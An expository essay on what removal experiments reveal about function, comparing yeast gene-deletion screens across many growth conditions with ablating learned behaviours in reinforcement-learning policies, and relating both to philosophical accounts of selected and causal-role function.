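# Testing whether a learned behaviour has a function: yeast gene deletions and policy ablation across conditions

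## What is measured when a gene or a behaviour is removed

Biologists and machine-learning researchers often find out what a part of a complicated system does by removing it, leaving the rest alone, and measuring how well the system performs. A drop in performance means the part was contributing something, but when performance doesn't change, researchers usually conclude that the part does nothing.

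That second conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. An unchanged score means only that removing the part made no detectable difference under the test conditions, which may be very few of the conditions in which the system has to work. Baker's yeast is the standard example. Most of its genes can be deleted without visible harm while it grows in a rich laboratory broth. Yet *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* summarises a screen in which Hillenmeyer and colleagues found 97% of genes necessary for optimal growth in at least one condition. A researcher can make the same mistake with an artificial agent that has learned by reward, by removing one of its habits, seeing no change in its average score, and concluding that the habit is a purposeless byproduct of training.

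### Deleting a gene, ablating a behaviour

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. Between 1998 and 2002, a consortium of laboratories set out to delete every yeast gene, one at a time, by replacing its whole coding stretch, from start signal to stop signal, with a marker gene that lets the cell survive a particular drug. Each resulting strain, called a deletion strain, lacks exactly one gene. Giaever and Nislow (2014), in *The Yeast Deletion Collection*, report that 18.7% of the 5,916 genes in the 2002 count are essential, meaning that the yeast does not grow at all without them. Of the strains that survived, 15% grew slowly in rich medium, which leaves about seven genes in ten whose loss had no visible effect there.

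These screens measure fitness as a strain's growth rate relative to the other strains in a stated condition, so each fitness value is specific to that condition. Nearly every deletion strain carries two short DNA sequences, called barcodes, that no other strain has. Researchers can therefore grow thousands of strains together in one flask and count the barcodes at the end, when those of slow-growing strains will be scarce. Yeast cells can carry two copies of each gene, and Giaever and Nislow describe a screen of strains that had lost only one of the two. Losing one copy slowed growth in rich medium for about 3% of genes, and over half of those genes were related to the ribosome, the cell's machinery for making protein. Many of these defects disappeared in a sparser medium, where every strain grows more slowly. The researchers who ran the screen suspected that protein production limits growth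 only when growth is fast.

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns from reward. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or the layout of a game board, and takes an action. Its environment then supplies a number, the reward. The policy is the trained rule that maps observations to actions. In current systems, the policy is usually computed by a neural network with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game. The return is the total reward the policy collects in one episode. Many researchers discount it, so that a reward counts for a little less with each step of delay.

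During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. During evaluation, researchers hold the weights fixed, run the policy on a set of episodes and report the average return. These episodes may differ from the training episodes. For example, researchers may train a policy on thousands of randomly generated levels with noisy sensors and changing opponents, then score it on a few dozen clean levels.

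Ablation means removing a behaviour from a trained policy, or a part from its network, and measuring what changes. The agent must still do something at the step where the behaviour occurred, and what it does instead is the replacement action. So an ablation always compares two complete policies, much as a gene deletion compares an ordinary yeast cell with one that has a drug-resistance marker in the gene's place.

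### Selected functions and byproducts

Saying that a part has a "function" can mean that it now contributes to something the system can do, or that it is there because of something it did in the past. The philosophical literature calls an effect of the historical sort a selected effect. From here on, a selected function is an effect that explains why evolution or training kept a trait. A trait can also be useful by accident, like a nose that supports a pair of glasses, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, uses the example of zebra stripes. If the biologists he cites are right, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Stripes also entertain people on safari, but that doesn't explain why zebras have them. A byproduct is a trait that persists without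 having been favoured for any effect of its own, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps.

Ablation measures what a gene or behaviour contributes now. This is only evidence about how the gene or behaviour came to be there, and it can mislead in either direction. A broken arm still has its function, though it can no longer perform it. Feathers may have spread because of their role in mating displays and become useful for flight later. Plucking a bird today would then reveal a contribution to flight that had nothing to do with how feathers first spread.

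### The average loss and what it can hide

Call a setting in which someone measures the loss a condition, written c. For yeast a condition is a growth medium or a drug. For a policy it is a set of levels, starting states, noise and opponents. The conditional loss d(c) is the drop in return that the ablation causes within condition c: the mean return of the intact policy in c, minus the mean return of the ablated one. Let D be a distribution over conditions, so that D(c) is the share of episodes that take place in c. The average loss from the ablation is then

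L(D) = Σ_c D(c) · d(c)

with the sum running over all conditions. For yeast, growth rate takes the place of return, and a test in a single medium is the special case in which D puts all its weight on one condition.

Suppose a legged robot has learned in simulation to walk on floors of varying grip, and it crouches and shortens its stride when the floor ahead looks shiny. A researcher ablates the crouch and finds L(D) close to zero on the evaluation episodes. The crouch may still have a function, because under the formula L(D) can be close to zero in three ways even when it does.

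If the evaluation contains no ice, then D(ice) = 0, and the ice term drops out of the sum however large d(ice) is. Running more episodes from the same evaluation doesn't help, because none of them will be icy either. The same problem arises when yeast is grown in rich medium and the deleted gene helps make a nutrient that the medium already supplies.

Ice may also be present but very rare. The chance that n independent episodes include no ice is (1 − D(ice))ⁿ, which is about 90% when one episode in a thousand is icy and the sample has a hundred episodes. Even if one icy episode does turn up, averaging divides its loss by a hundred, and ordinary variation between episodes can easily hide an effect that small. More episodes do help in this case, but slowly. If the condition is half as frequent, the researcher needs about twice as many episodes to see it as often.

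Someone deciding whether to keep the crouch in a robot that will work on dry floors can reasonably ignore a loss this rare. The loss may still help explain why the robot crouches, because ice may have been common in training.

The remaining possibility is cancellation. Crouching on a shiny but dry floor wastes time, so the ablated robot does slightly better there and d(dry) is negative. If dry floors are common and icy ones rare, a small frequent cost can offset a large occasional benefit:

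D(dry) · d(dry) + D(ice) · d(ice) = 0

When removing a part hurts in some conditions and helps in others, the effects can cancel, leaving an average of zero. That average is correct, and a larger sample will only estimate it more precisely, so the researcher has to report each condition separately to see the function. Removing a part can increase fitness. In *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants*, the effects of deletion in 37 yeast strains ranged from a fitness loss of 24% per generation to a gain of 4%. In *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, most gene deletions in a complex simulated organism that had evolved lowered fitness by less than 3%, and a few raised it by up to 0.5%. Neither result shows the same deletion helping in one condition and hurting in another, which cancellation requires.

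If the robot could tell ice from a wet shine, training could confine the crouch to ice, and the crouch would no longer reduce performance on dry floors. Cancellation is therefore most likely where the agent has to commit before it knows which condition it is in, as with insurance, or where the network treats the two conditions alike. Whether L is zero also depends on the mix of conditions. If there was more ice in training than in evaluation, L could have been clearly positive during training and zero in evaluation.

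### How far training resembles natural selection

To speak of a behaviour's selected function is to assume that training keeps behaviours for what they achieve, roughly as natural selection does. For simple learners this is close to a theorem. Evolutionary theorists describe selection among competing types with the replicator equation,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

where xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the population's average fitness. Types that do better than average grow. Now read xᵢ as the probability that an agent takes action i, and fᵢ as the reward it can expect from doing so. Cross learning is a simple rule under which each reward shifts the probability of the action that earned it. As its step size shrinks towards zero, its path converges to the path of the replicator equation, a result that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits to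 Börgers and Sarin (1997) and that *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) restates for games with two players. Where the agent meets many states, *Survival of the Fittest* (2024) updates the policy with one replicator equation per state, all running in parallel.

Ordinary gradient training changes this picture somewhat. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) considers a mixture of policies in which policy i has share wᵢ and earns reward rᵢ, and the average reward is R̄. The shares are computed from adjustable scores by the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities. Natural gradient ascent gives exactly the replicator equation. Standard gradient ascent gives a "warped" form of it, because the push on each score is wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄) and so shrinks with the share. The mixture still ends up concentrated on the best policies,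 but the score of a good policy that starts out rare rises slowly at first.

Real training also takes steps of finite size. For a simple choice among actions with random rewards, *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives a selection term proportional to the learning rate and a second term, proportional to the square of the learning rate, that depends on how variable the rewards are. An action can therefore become more or less likely for reasons other than its average reward.

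Natural selection acts on a population whose mutations arise without regard to usefulness and whose members leave more or fewer offspring, whereas gradient training typically changes one set of weights in a direction computed to improve it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes both with one equation. When the variants in a population cluster closely around their mean, the statistical slope of fitness on traits becomes a gradient, and the same expression describes an update to a single set of parameters. But he also calls the law a notational way of dividing up change, and a shared notation cannot settle whether training confers functions. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues for a category wider than natural selection, one that requires variation, some states that last longer than others,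 and enough continuity for gains to accumulate. He counts gradient training as an instance, though he says he includes the neural-network case mostly to stimulate ideas. He answers the objection that its variation is biased towards improvement by arguing that selective breeding is biased too.

The better argument for functions in trained policies comes from work on animal learning. Garson describes an animal that tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, gets food for pulling the lever, and pulls it more often afterwards. The reward explains why the animal now pulls levers, so lever-pulling has acquired a function within one lifetime and without offspring. His theory needs a restriction, because hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks they are hard in order to resist erosion. Garson therefore requires the competing items to form a population whose members affect one another's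 chances of persisting. Critics replied that rocks in a tumbler also affect one another's chances of persisting, so the requirement is not sufficient.

A policy's alternative actions compete because their probabilities sum to one, so one action can become more likely only if others become less likely. Individual weights do not compete in this way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) nevertheless extends the idea of function to weights, on the ground that training retains weight configurations that reduce prediction error. Attributing functions to behaviours seems safer than attributing them to weights.

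The analogy is weakest when states share weights. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows an exact match with a standard form of the replicator equation in the tabular case, where the policy stores separate numbers for each state and can change its behaviour in one state without affecting the others. A neural network computes its actions in every state from the same weights, so an update that makes the robot crouch on ice may also make it crouch on staircases, where crouching never earned any reward. The staircase crouch will persist as a byproduct unless it reduces reward enough for later updates to remove it.

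## What the yeast deletion screens found

A single test isn't enough to distinguish a byproduct like the staircase crouch from a habit that helps in conditions the test didn't cover. Yeast researchers had the same problem with the several thousand genes that a cell can survive losing. Over two decades they grew the same deletion strains in many conditions, and the share of genes that seemed useless shrank as the number of conditions grew.

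### From a flask of yeast to a score for each gene

For *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (2002), Giaever, Chu and colleagues froze their strains as a mixture with roughly equal amounts of each. To start an experiment, they took about six million cells, around a thousand of each strain, and let them recover overnight in rich medium. They then moved the culture into the test medium, such as a very salty one, and diluted it with fresh medium as it grew denser. They always kept at least a thousand or so cells per strain, because a strain with only a handful of cells can disappear from the culture by chance.

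After 5 and 15 generations, the researchers took samples, extracted the DNA and copied the barcodes. Every barcode sits between short sequences that are the same in all strains, so a single reaction copies the barcodes of thousands of strains. They measured the amount of each barcode by washing the copies over a chip that carried a matching strand for every barcode. Later laboratories sequenced and counted the copies instead, which Giaever and Nislow recommend because chips give distorted readings when a barcode is very abundant.

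Longer growth makes small defects easier to see. Suppose a strain grows more slowly than the rest by a fraction s. While the others double g times, it doubles only (1 − s)g times, so its share of the culture falls to

2^(−sg)

of what it was, as long as most strains grow normally. A strain that is 5% slower keeps 84% of its share after five generations and 59% after fifteen. A strain that grows at half speed is down to 18% after five generations, and after fifteen it has almost gone.

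The score also depends on what researchers compare the final sample with. If they compare it with the starting mixture, a strain that grows slowly everywhere will score badly in every medium. If they compare it with the same mixture grown without the drug or stress, only strains that grow worse than they usually do will stand out. In the notation introduced for policies, a comparison with untreated cells measures d(c) − d(rich), the extra loss in condition c. A gene whose deletion slowed growth by 20% in every medium would show no effect on that measure.

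The 2002 screen used an untreated comparison of this sort. Berkeley Lab's *Analysis Procedure* explains that the researchers calculated how likely a strain's barcode readings would be if it were growing in ordinary rich medium at 30 °C. They averaged this likelihood over four readings and took its negative natural logarithm, so a score of 20 corresponds to a likelihood of about two in a billion. They required scores above 20 in both five-generation experiments and above 100 in both fifteen-generation ones. How extreme these scores are depends on a model of the noise, and the researchers set the cutoffs partly by comparing the strains they identified with what biologists already knew.

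Pooled growth seems to detect more than older methods, which involve growing each strain as a separate colony and comparing colony sizes. Giaever and Nislow compare several screens for genes that yeast needs for respiration. Three colony-based screens agreed on 176 genes, about half of what each had found. An earlier pooled screen had found all 176 and about 300 more that the colony screens missed. The additional genes included far more respiration genes than expected by chance.

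### Strains that keep one copy

A homozygous deletion strain has lost both copies of a gene, and a heterozygous deletion strain has lost one. Essential genes have no homozygous deletion strain, so researchers begin with a heterozygous strain and make it produce spores, each with a single set of chromosomes. If none of the spores that inherit the deletion can grow, the gene is essential. *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* reports that 356 of the 2,026 genes in the first part of the collection yielded no living spores with the deletion.

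The heterozygous collection is larger, with 5,916 strains against 4,757 homozygous strains in 2002, but losing one copy of a gene usually does very little. For the few genes where it slows growth in rich medium, Giaever and Nislow put the typical reduction in growth at 3–5%, against 10–50% when a cell has no working copy. However, a cell with one copy often has less of the protein to spare, so a drug that blocks the protein may harm it at a dose that an ordinary cell tolerates. Researchers have used this to find what drugs act on. They found, for example, that cladosporin blocks a protein that attaches the amino acid lysine to the molecules that carry it to the ribosome.

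Testing only the homozygous strains would miss some genes that affect the cell's response to a toxin. A screen with a toxin that some yeasts produce to kill others identified 42 genes whose deletion changed the response only when one copy remained, and 41 of them were essential.

### What the 80% figure leaves out

The often-quoted figure that yeast can do without 80% of its genes refers only to survival, so it includes genes whose loss slows growth in rich medium. Giaever, Chu and colleagues measured growth rates from 12% to 90% of normal in the slow-growing deletion strains, which account for about 12% of all genes. Together with the essential genes, about 31% of genes are ones whose loss kills the cell or visibly slows its growth, even in a medium that supplies nearly everything a cell needs.

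More sensitive measurement would probably raise that share. An earlier project disrupted the genes on one of yeast's sixteen chromosomes and found that 39% of the disruptions caused a general growth defect, ranging continuously from slight to severe. Giaever and Nislow also mention a method that reliably detects 1% differences in growth, but only for a few strains at a time. So a result of "no effect in rich medium" partly reflects how sensitive the measurement was.

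Changing the medium revealed many more genes. Giaever, Chu and colleagues tested high salt, high sorbitol (a sugar alcohol), the sugar galactose, alkaline medium, a minimal medium and the antifungal drug nystatin. They identified 62 strains that were unusually sensitive to salt, 47 of them new despite two earlier genome-wide searches for such genes. Another 128 were sensitive to alkali, 100 of them to alkali specifically. When the researchers left only lysine, threonine or tryptophan out of the medium, the screen identified every gene already known to help make the missing amino acid. Rich medium supplies all three amino acids, so a screen in rich medium doesn't reveal what those genes do.

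The same study found that increased gene activity in a condition was a poor guide to which genes the cell needed there, so measuring activity could not replace deleting the genes. Of the genes whose activity rose significantly in galactose, fewer than 7% were also needed for normal growth in it. The share was 3.0% in alkaline medium, 0.88% in high salt and 0.34% in sorbitol. Many genes that the cells did need showed no significant change in activity. Giaever, Chu and colleagues suggest that cells under stress may activate many genes of which only a few help, or that duplicated genes compensate for one another.

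A deletion can also damage more than its target, because yeast genes lie close together. One of the ten genes newly linked to growth on galactose was probably identified only because deleting it also damaged a neighbouring gene that yeast needs to use that sugar. Similarly, the deleted stretch in one of the strains sensitive to high sorbitol overlapped a gene already known to protect against high sorbitol.

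### More than a thousand assays

Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008) took the same approach much further, running 1,144 assays with chemicals or other stresses across the two collections. *Chromatin Regulation and Gene Centrality Are Essential for Controlling Fitness Pleiotropy*, which used their data, lists 418 assays on 4,742 homozygous strains and 726 on 4,956 heterozygous ones. That makes about 5.6 million comparisons between a strain's growth with and without treatment, so Hillenmeyer and colleagues needed strict thresholds. They counted an effect only if its P value was below 10⁻⁵ in a homozygous strain or below 10⁻⁶ in a heterozygous one. A P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect on the strain.

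Even with these thresholds, 97% of deletions had a growth phenotype (a measurable effect on growth), compared with the 31% that are lethal or visibly harmful in rich medium. The researchers concluded that "nearly all genes are essential for optimal growth in at least one condition". "Essential" has a much weaker meaning here than in the 2002 count. It means that in at least one assay, the strain grew measurably worse than it did without the treatment.

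The 97% also combines two different kinds of removal: deleting one copy of a gene and deleting both. *Chromatin Regulation and Gene Centrality* compared how widely each gene mattered under the two kinds of deletion, using 119 conditions in which both collections were tested, and found a very low correlation. A gene that matters in many conditions when it is missing entirely may matter in few when one copy remains, and vice versa. This is a reason to report partial and complete removal of a behaviour separately when ablating a policy.

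Hillenmeyer and colleagues also plotted the share of genes with a phenotype against the number of experiments. A curve like this can never fall, because a gene stays counted once deleting it has an effect in any experiment. How fast the curve rises depends on how many conditions researchers test, which ones they choose, and what they count as an effect.

### The choice of conditions and the threshold

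Dudley and colleagues (2005) tested 4,710 deletion mutants in 21 conditions and found 767 (16%) whose growth suffered. Entian (1999), working before the collection was complete, put viable deletion mutants through 20 test systems and found phenotypes for two-thirds of them, four times Dudley's share with almost the same number of tests. Entian's tests ranged from quick general ones to highly specific ones, so they probably covered a wider variety of ways a cell can go wrong. Reporting only that a part had no effect in 20 tests therefore omits much of what a reader needs, such as how varied the tests were.

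The standard strains also can't be used for some of the most natural tests. For convenience in the laboratory, they lack several genes for making nutrients, so even the "minimal" medium of the 2002 screen had to contain histidine, leucine and uracil. In *Broad metabolic sensitivity profiling of a prototrophic yeast deletion collection*, researchers used strains that can make these nutrients themselves and grew them on 28 combinations of carbon and nitrogen sources. They looked separately at mutants that had grown at more than 98% of the normal rate in a complete medium, which would have seemed unharmed if tested only in that medium. Their threshold was looser than Hillenmeyer and colleagues', and they expected about a fifth of the significant effects in each condition to be false positives.

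The same pattern appears in genes that don't code for proteins. Transfer RNAs carry amino acids to the ribosome, and yeast has several genes for many of them. Bloom-Ackermann and colleagues (2014) deleted these genes and found that most deletions had no appreciable effect in rich medium. More effects appeared in harsher conditions, and related genes often compensated for the missing one. This compensation can hide a gene's contribution even in conditions where the cell badly needs its product, because another gene still supplies it.

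The highest share comes from fission yeast, a distant relative of baker's yeast. *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning* reports that 3,492 of 3,506 mutants (99.6%) showed a phenotype in at least one of 129 conditions. Because each condition had only four repeats, the researchers did not use P values and instead counted any change in growth of at least 10% relative to the same mutant in standard medium. By this threshold, they found 55,577 cases of slower growth and 47,943 of faster growth, or about 23% of all tests if they measured every mutant in every condition.

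The 99.6% is not very informative when the hit rate is that high. If each test had an independent 23% chance of a hit, six conditions would give 79% of mutants a phenotype, and twenty would give more than 99% of them one. The remaining hundred or so conditions would add almost nothing. In nearly half of the effects, the mutant did better than expected under the stress. These differences are real if the measurements are right, but they are not evidence that the cell needed the gene under that stress.

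Some 38 mutants showed phenotypes in 100 to 118 conditions. The researchers had also picked out 124 unstudied genes that seemed important to study. Mutants lacking these genes averaged 19.4 phenotypes, compared with 29.9 for the other mutants. Perhaps biologists had overlooked some of these genes because deleting them has visible effects in fewer conditions.

### How often a typical gene matters

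Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, made it possible to ask how often deleting a gene has an effect. Asking only whether it ever has one discards most of the data. The team searched for every published screen that tested at least 1,000 of the homozygous or haploid deletion strains, and assembled 14,495 screens from 531 studies. Their collection, Yeast Phenome, covers work published between November 2000 and May 2022.

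The screens measured different things on different scales, so Turco and colleagues rescaled the results. Assuming that most deletions do little, they took the most common value in each screen as the reference and expressed every strain's result as a number of standard deviations from it. They called a phenotype strong if it was more than three standard deviations from the reference in either direction.

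Almost every gene has at least one strong phenotype in the collection, but the median gene has one in only 0.6% of screens. The mean is higher, at 1.8%, because a minority of genes show effects very often. The top tenth of genes have rates above 4.5%, with a maximum of 31%. The bottom tenth have rates below 0.3%, close to the 0.27% expected by chance beyond three standard deviations in a normal distribution.

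These rates make it possible to work out roughly how the share of genes with a phenotype should grow. If a gene shows an effect in a fraction r of screens, and the screens are independent, its chance of showing at least one effect in n screens is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The table uses the numbers of conditions or assays in the screens of Giaever, Dudley, the fission yeast researchers and Hillenmeyer.

| Number of screens | Gene with a rate of 0.3% | Median gene, 0.6% | Gene at the mean rate, 1.8% |
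|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 21 | 6% | 12% | 32% |
| 129 | 32% | 54% | 90% |
| 1,144 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The median gene matters in about one screen in 170, so a researcher who tries 21 conditions will probably see no effect from deleting it, while one who tries 1,144 will almost certainly see one. A verdict of "useless" or "needed" therefore depends on how many conditions the researcher tries. The 16% that Dudley and colleagues found in 21 conditions is about what one would expect from the table.

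The calculation is rough, mainly because the screens are far from independent. The genes for making tryptophan, an amino acid, are the best example. The five genes for the last part of the tryptophan pathway have strong phenotypes in 12.5% of screens on average, about seven times the mean for all genes. Together with four genes for an earlier part of the pathway, they account for sensitivities to 1,138 chemicals. A cell without them has to import its tryptophan. Cold and high pressure both reduce the amount of the main protein that brings tryptophan into the cell, and mutants in these genes grow badly under either condition. Turco and colleagues infer that the 1,138 chemicals also interfere with the uptake or use of tryptophan, directly or indirectly.

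If they are right, more than a thousand differently named conditions affect these genes largely in the same way, by leaving the cell with too little tryptophan. A long list of treatments can therefore contain much less variety than its length suggests, and the real curve should climb more slowly than the figures in the table. Turco and colleagues give some idea of how much variety there is. They looked for the combinations of screens along which the mutants differ most, and 273 such combinations accounted for half of all the variation.

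The mix of screens also reflects what researchers found easy or interesting to test, and a different mix would have produced different rates. Researchers measured growth in 53% of the screens, and 96% of the environments they used for this involved a chemical. In another 42%, they measured the activity of other genes in about 1,500 of the mutants, mostly in a single ordinary environment, so the 14,495 screens cover far fewer than 14,495 conditions.

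To see how far this bias mattered, Turco and colleagues compared the phenotype rates with data on genetic interactions, which show how the effect of deleting one gene changes when a second is also missing. Researchers have collected these data for nearly all pairs of genes, so the choice of conditions distorts them much less. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.63 across biological processes. This suggests that the differences in phenotype rate are largely real and depend on how well the cell can compensate for a lost gene. Consistent with this, genes with many phenotypes were more likely to lack a close duplicate in the genome. But genes for transport inside the cell and for controlling other genes had more phenotypes than their interactions predicted. Either researchers designed more screens around these processes, or many of the usual test conditions happen to require them.

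Repeating a screen does not always give the same list of genes. Eight laboratory screens tested growth on glycerol, which yeast can use only if it can respire. On average, 71% of the mutants that failed to grow in one screen failed in at least five of the eight, but failure to grow on glycerol is a strong effect in a well-understood condition. Across 164 pairs of screens with similar conditions, only 30% of the pairs gave closely similar results gene by gene. Agreement was better for pairs from the same laboratory, and when Turco and colleagues compared groups of related genes. Single effects that appear once in a thousand assays therefore deserve less trust than a pattern across related genes.

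These results come from particular strains of yeast, and a gene's importance can depend on the rest of the genome. When researchers built a second deletion collection in another strain, Sigma 1278b, they found genes that were essential only in that strain. Building such a collection is slow. In *Saturated Transposon Analysis in Yeast as a one-step method*, Kingma, Dolsma and colleagues estimate the fitness effects of disrupting genes across the genome from one large set of random DNA insertions, which should make it easier to repeat the test in other strains.

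*Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* (2024) compared the effects of deleting the same 100 genes in two strains of baker's yeast. Each gene codes for a transcription factor, a protein that raises or lowers the activity of other genes. About 85% of the deletions' effects on other genes' activity did not carry over from one strain to the other, and measurements of 184 features of cell shape showed a similar pattern. These results concern gene activity and cell shape, so they may exaggerate how much growth defects differ between strains. The shared effects tended to involve the deleted gene's known function, while the others looked more like ad hoc reactions to its absence.

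## What a growth defect in one condition says about past selection

Suppose a researcher tests a deletion strain in a thousand drugs and finds that it grows slowly in one of them. This doesn't show that yeast has kept the gene because it protects cells against that drug or something like it. The slow growth may be a chance result, or some other peculiarity of the strain may cause it. Even if the missing gene is the cause, wild yeast may never have encountered the drug. Natural selection can also preserve a gene whose contribution is far too small for a growth assay to detect, so normal growth in every drug wouldn't show that the gene has no function.

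### How many effects chance would produce

A gene that does nothing will still appear to have effects if researchers test it often enough. Normally distributed noise produces a strong phenotype in 0.27% of tests, so such a gene would have about 39 strong phenotypes if it were tested in all 14,495 screens that Turco and colleagues collected. Most genes would have fewer, because 42% of the screens covered only about 1,500 mutants. A gene outside that group has results from at most about 8,400 screens and would have about 23 by chance.

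With 23 strong phenotypes expected by chance, the probability that a gene has none is less than one in a billion. If the noise is normally distributed, virtually every gene would therefore have a strong phenotype even if every gene were dispensable. Turco and colleagues did find that virtually every gene has one, but they take this as support for the idea that no gene is truly dispensable.

Counts of strong phenotypes can mean little. In the preprint of *Global analysis of the yeast knock-out phenome*, Turco, Chang and colleagues (2022) report that 527 of 688 genes with no experimentally confirmed protein have at least ten strong phenotypes, but chance alone would give most genes more than ten. Only 46 genes remained when they required a phenotype rate above 1% and a pattern of effects resembling that of a well-studied gene.

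The estimate of 23 is probably too high for some genes, since a few have rates close to zero. The standard deviation in each screen reflects the real effects of other deletions as well as noise, so a strain that varies only because of noise may rarely fall as far as three standard deviations from the centre.

The 1,144 assays of 2008 used much stricter thresholds. The homozygous and heterozygous assays together would give each gene an expected number of chance effects of only

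418 × 10⁻⁵ + 726 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.005

About half a percent of genes would show an effect by chance, or just over 1% if the looser threshold applied to every assay. The researchers found effects for 97%, so chance cannot explain the result if the P values are right.

P values this small depend on the shape of the noise far from its centre, where few measurements are available to check it. Suppose the noise followed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal distribution near the middle but produces more extreme values. If researchers calculated one-sided P values from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, a P value of 10⁻⁵ or less would turn up about once in 740 measurements, and one of 10⁻⁶ or less about once in 1,200. The same calculation would then give 1.2 chance effects per gene, and around two genes in three would have at least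 one.

The real noise probably has thinner tails than this t distribution, which would put 1.2% of measurements beyond three standard deviations. That is twice the rate of the median gene in Yeast Phenome, although those screens come from many laboratories and use a different scale. Still, the example shows that a very strict threshold is reliable only if the noise model behind it is accurate.

Agreement between related strains is better protection against noise. Noise in separate strains should be unrelated, so it should not make strains that lack different genes of one pathway respond alike. Turco and colleagues compared the five strains that lack genes for the last part of the tryptophan pathway, across all the screens. Their average similarity was 0.60, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern.

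### Two accounts of function

A real effect can support different claims about function. In "Functional Analysis" (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system that we want to explain. Philosophers now call this a causal-role function, and identifying one doesn't require knowing anything about the part's past. If losing a gene slows yeast's growth in ibuprofen, on this account the gene has a function there because it helps explain how yeast grows in ibuprofen.

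Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) developed the selected-effect account, on which a trait's functions are the past effects that explain why it persists. On this account, helping yeast grow in ibuprofen is a function of a gene only if the yeast's ancestors encountered ibuprofen, or something that posed the same problem, and did better because of the gene.

On the historical account, a broken arm keeps its function because of what arms did for earlier generations. Cummins's account less easily explains why the arm still has a function, since it no longer contributes anything. His defenders can reply that biologists mostly want to know how a system works, and that they worked out what the heart does long before the theory of natural selection.

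There is no need to settle the dispute to interpret a deletion screen, as long as the conclusion matches the evidence. The screen measures causal roles. A claim about selected function also needs a history, which one can write in the same form as the average loss from an ablation. Let s(c) be the fractional cost of losing the gene in condition c, and P(c) the share of past generations that lived in c. The average cost was

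s = Σ_c P(c) · s(c)

and a condition that ancestors never met adds nothing to it, however large s(c) is. Deletion screens estimate s(c) for many conditions, but they provide almost no information about P(c). (Someone who has trained a policy is better off, because they can look up or rerun the conditions it trained in.)

This is a serious limitation for Yeast Phenome, since 96% of its growth environments involve a chemical compound. Many of the compounds are proprietary, with no public name or structure, so outsiders can't judge whether wild yeast ever encountered anything similar. Some compounds probably resemble toxins that plants, bacteria or other fungi make. A synthetic drug may then be a fair substitute for the natural toxin, but researchers have to argue for that case by case.

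### A thousand sensitivities from one weakness

The genes for making tryptophan illustrate how the two accounts differ. Strains that lack them are sensitive to 1,138 compounds at a looser threshold of two standard deviations. If each sensitivity meant a separate function, these genes would have more than a thousand functions, such as protecting yeast from ibuprofen, the pesticide rotenone, the antifungal clotrimazole and a precursor of human hormones.

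These compounds differ so much in structure and action that Turco and colleagues doubt they all block the proteins that bring tryptophan into the cell. They think the compounds more likely disturb the cell's outer membrane, where those proteins sit. Ibuprofen can insert into artificial membranes. Cold and high pressure, which harm the same mutants, change how fluid membranes are. And most of the mutants die if they also lack certain genes for making ergosterol, a main component of yeast membranes.

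This is still a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why damage to the membrane should affect tryptophan more than other nutrients. Turco and colleagues suggest that cells may be unusually sensitive to a shortage of tryptophan because it is the largest and rarest amino acid and takes the most energy to make. Strains that could not make arginine, lysine or threonine did not share the sensitivities, so the problem seems to be a lack of tryptophan in particular.

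Whatever the mechanism is, the simplest historical explanation is that selection kept these genes because they make tryptophan when the surroundings don't supply enough. Resistance to ibuprofen would then be a consequence of having plenty of tryptophan. A single selected function can produce more than a thousand causal roles, so the number of conditions in which a gene matters is a poor guide to how many effects selection favoured. Similarly, if ablating the robot's crouch causes losses on ice, on gravel and in strong wind, all three may occur because the robot's centre of gravity is higher without the crouch.

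A condition can also be familiar to wild yeast but unnatural in strength. Yeast makes ethanol, so it must often have lived with some of it. In *Regulatory and evolutionary adaptation of yeast to acute lethal ethanol stress*, Yang and Tavazoie (2020) exposed a pool of about 4,500 deletion strains to 24.5% ethanol for two minutes. That is stronger than fermentation normally produces, and enough to kill 99% of ordinary cells. They found 735 deletions that reduced survival. Their deletion results agreed with work on milder ethanol stress for only 8 of the 50 genes they compared, although the broader pathways did agree. Earlier researchers had found that the genes associated with tolerance differed even between 8% and 11% ethanol.

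Another 192 deletions made the cells more likely to survive. Five of the twenty most beneficial ones removed a part of the ribosome. Ribosomal genes that make yeast vulnerable to ethanol clearly do so as a side effect of what they do the rest of the time, and selection did not keep them for that reason. Some of the 735 genes whose deletion was harmful may likewise protect the cells only as a side effect.

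### Protection against other mutations

Deleting some genes harms the cell only when another gene is also missing. Biologists call two deletions synthetically lethal if the cell can survive either one but not both. Each gene then protects the cell against the loss of the other, but selection may or may not have kept it for that reason.

*Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (Lehner, 2010) compared the number of environments in which each gene mattered with its number of synthetically lethal partners. Across 4,656 genes the rank correlation was 0.39, and it was still 0.34 after excluding conditions that involved small-molecule drugs. Theoretical work suggests that selection can favour protection against mutations only in limited circumstances, whereas coping with a change in the environment is beneficial immediately. Lehner therefore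 argues that protection against mutations is generally a byproduct of selection for coping with the environment. The correlation is consistent with this argument, but can't by itself show which effect selection acted on.

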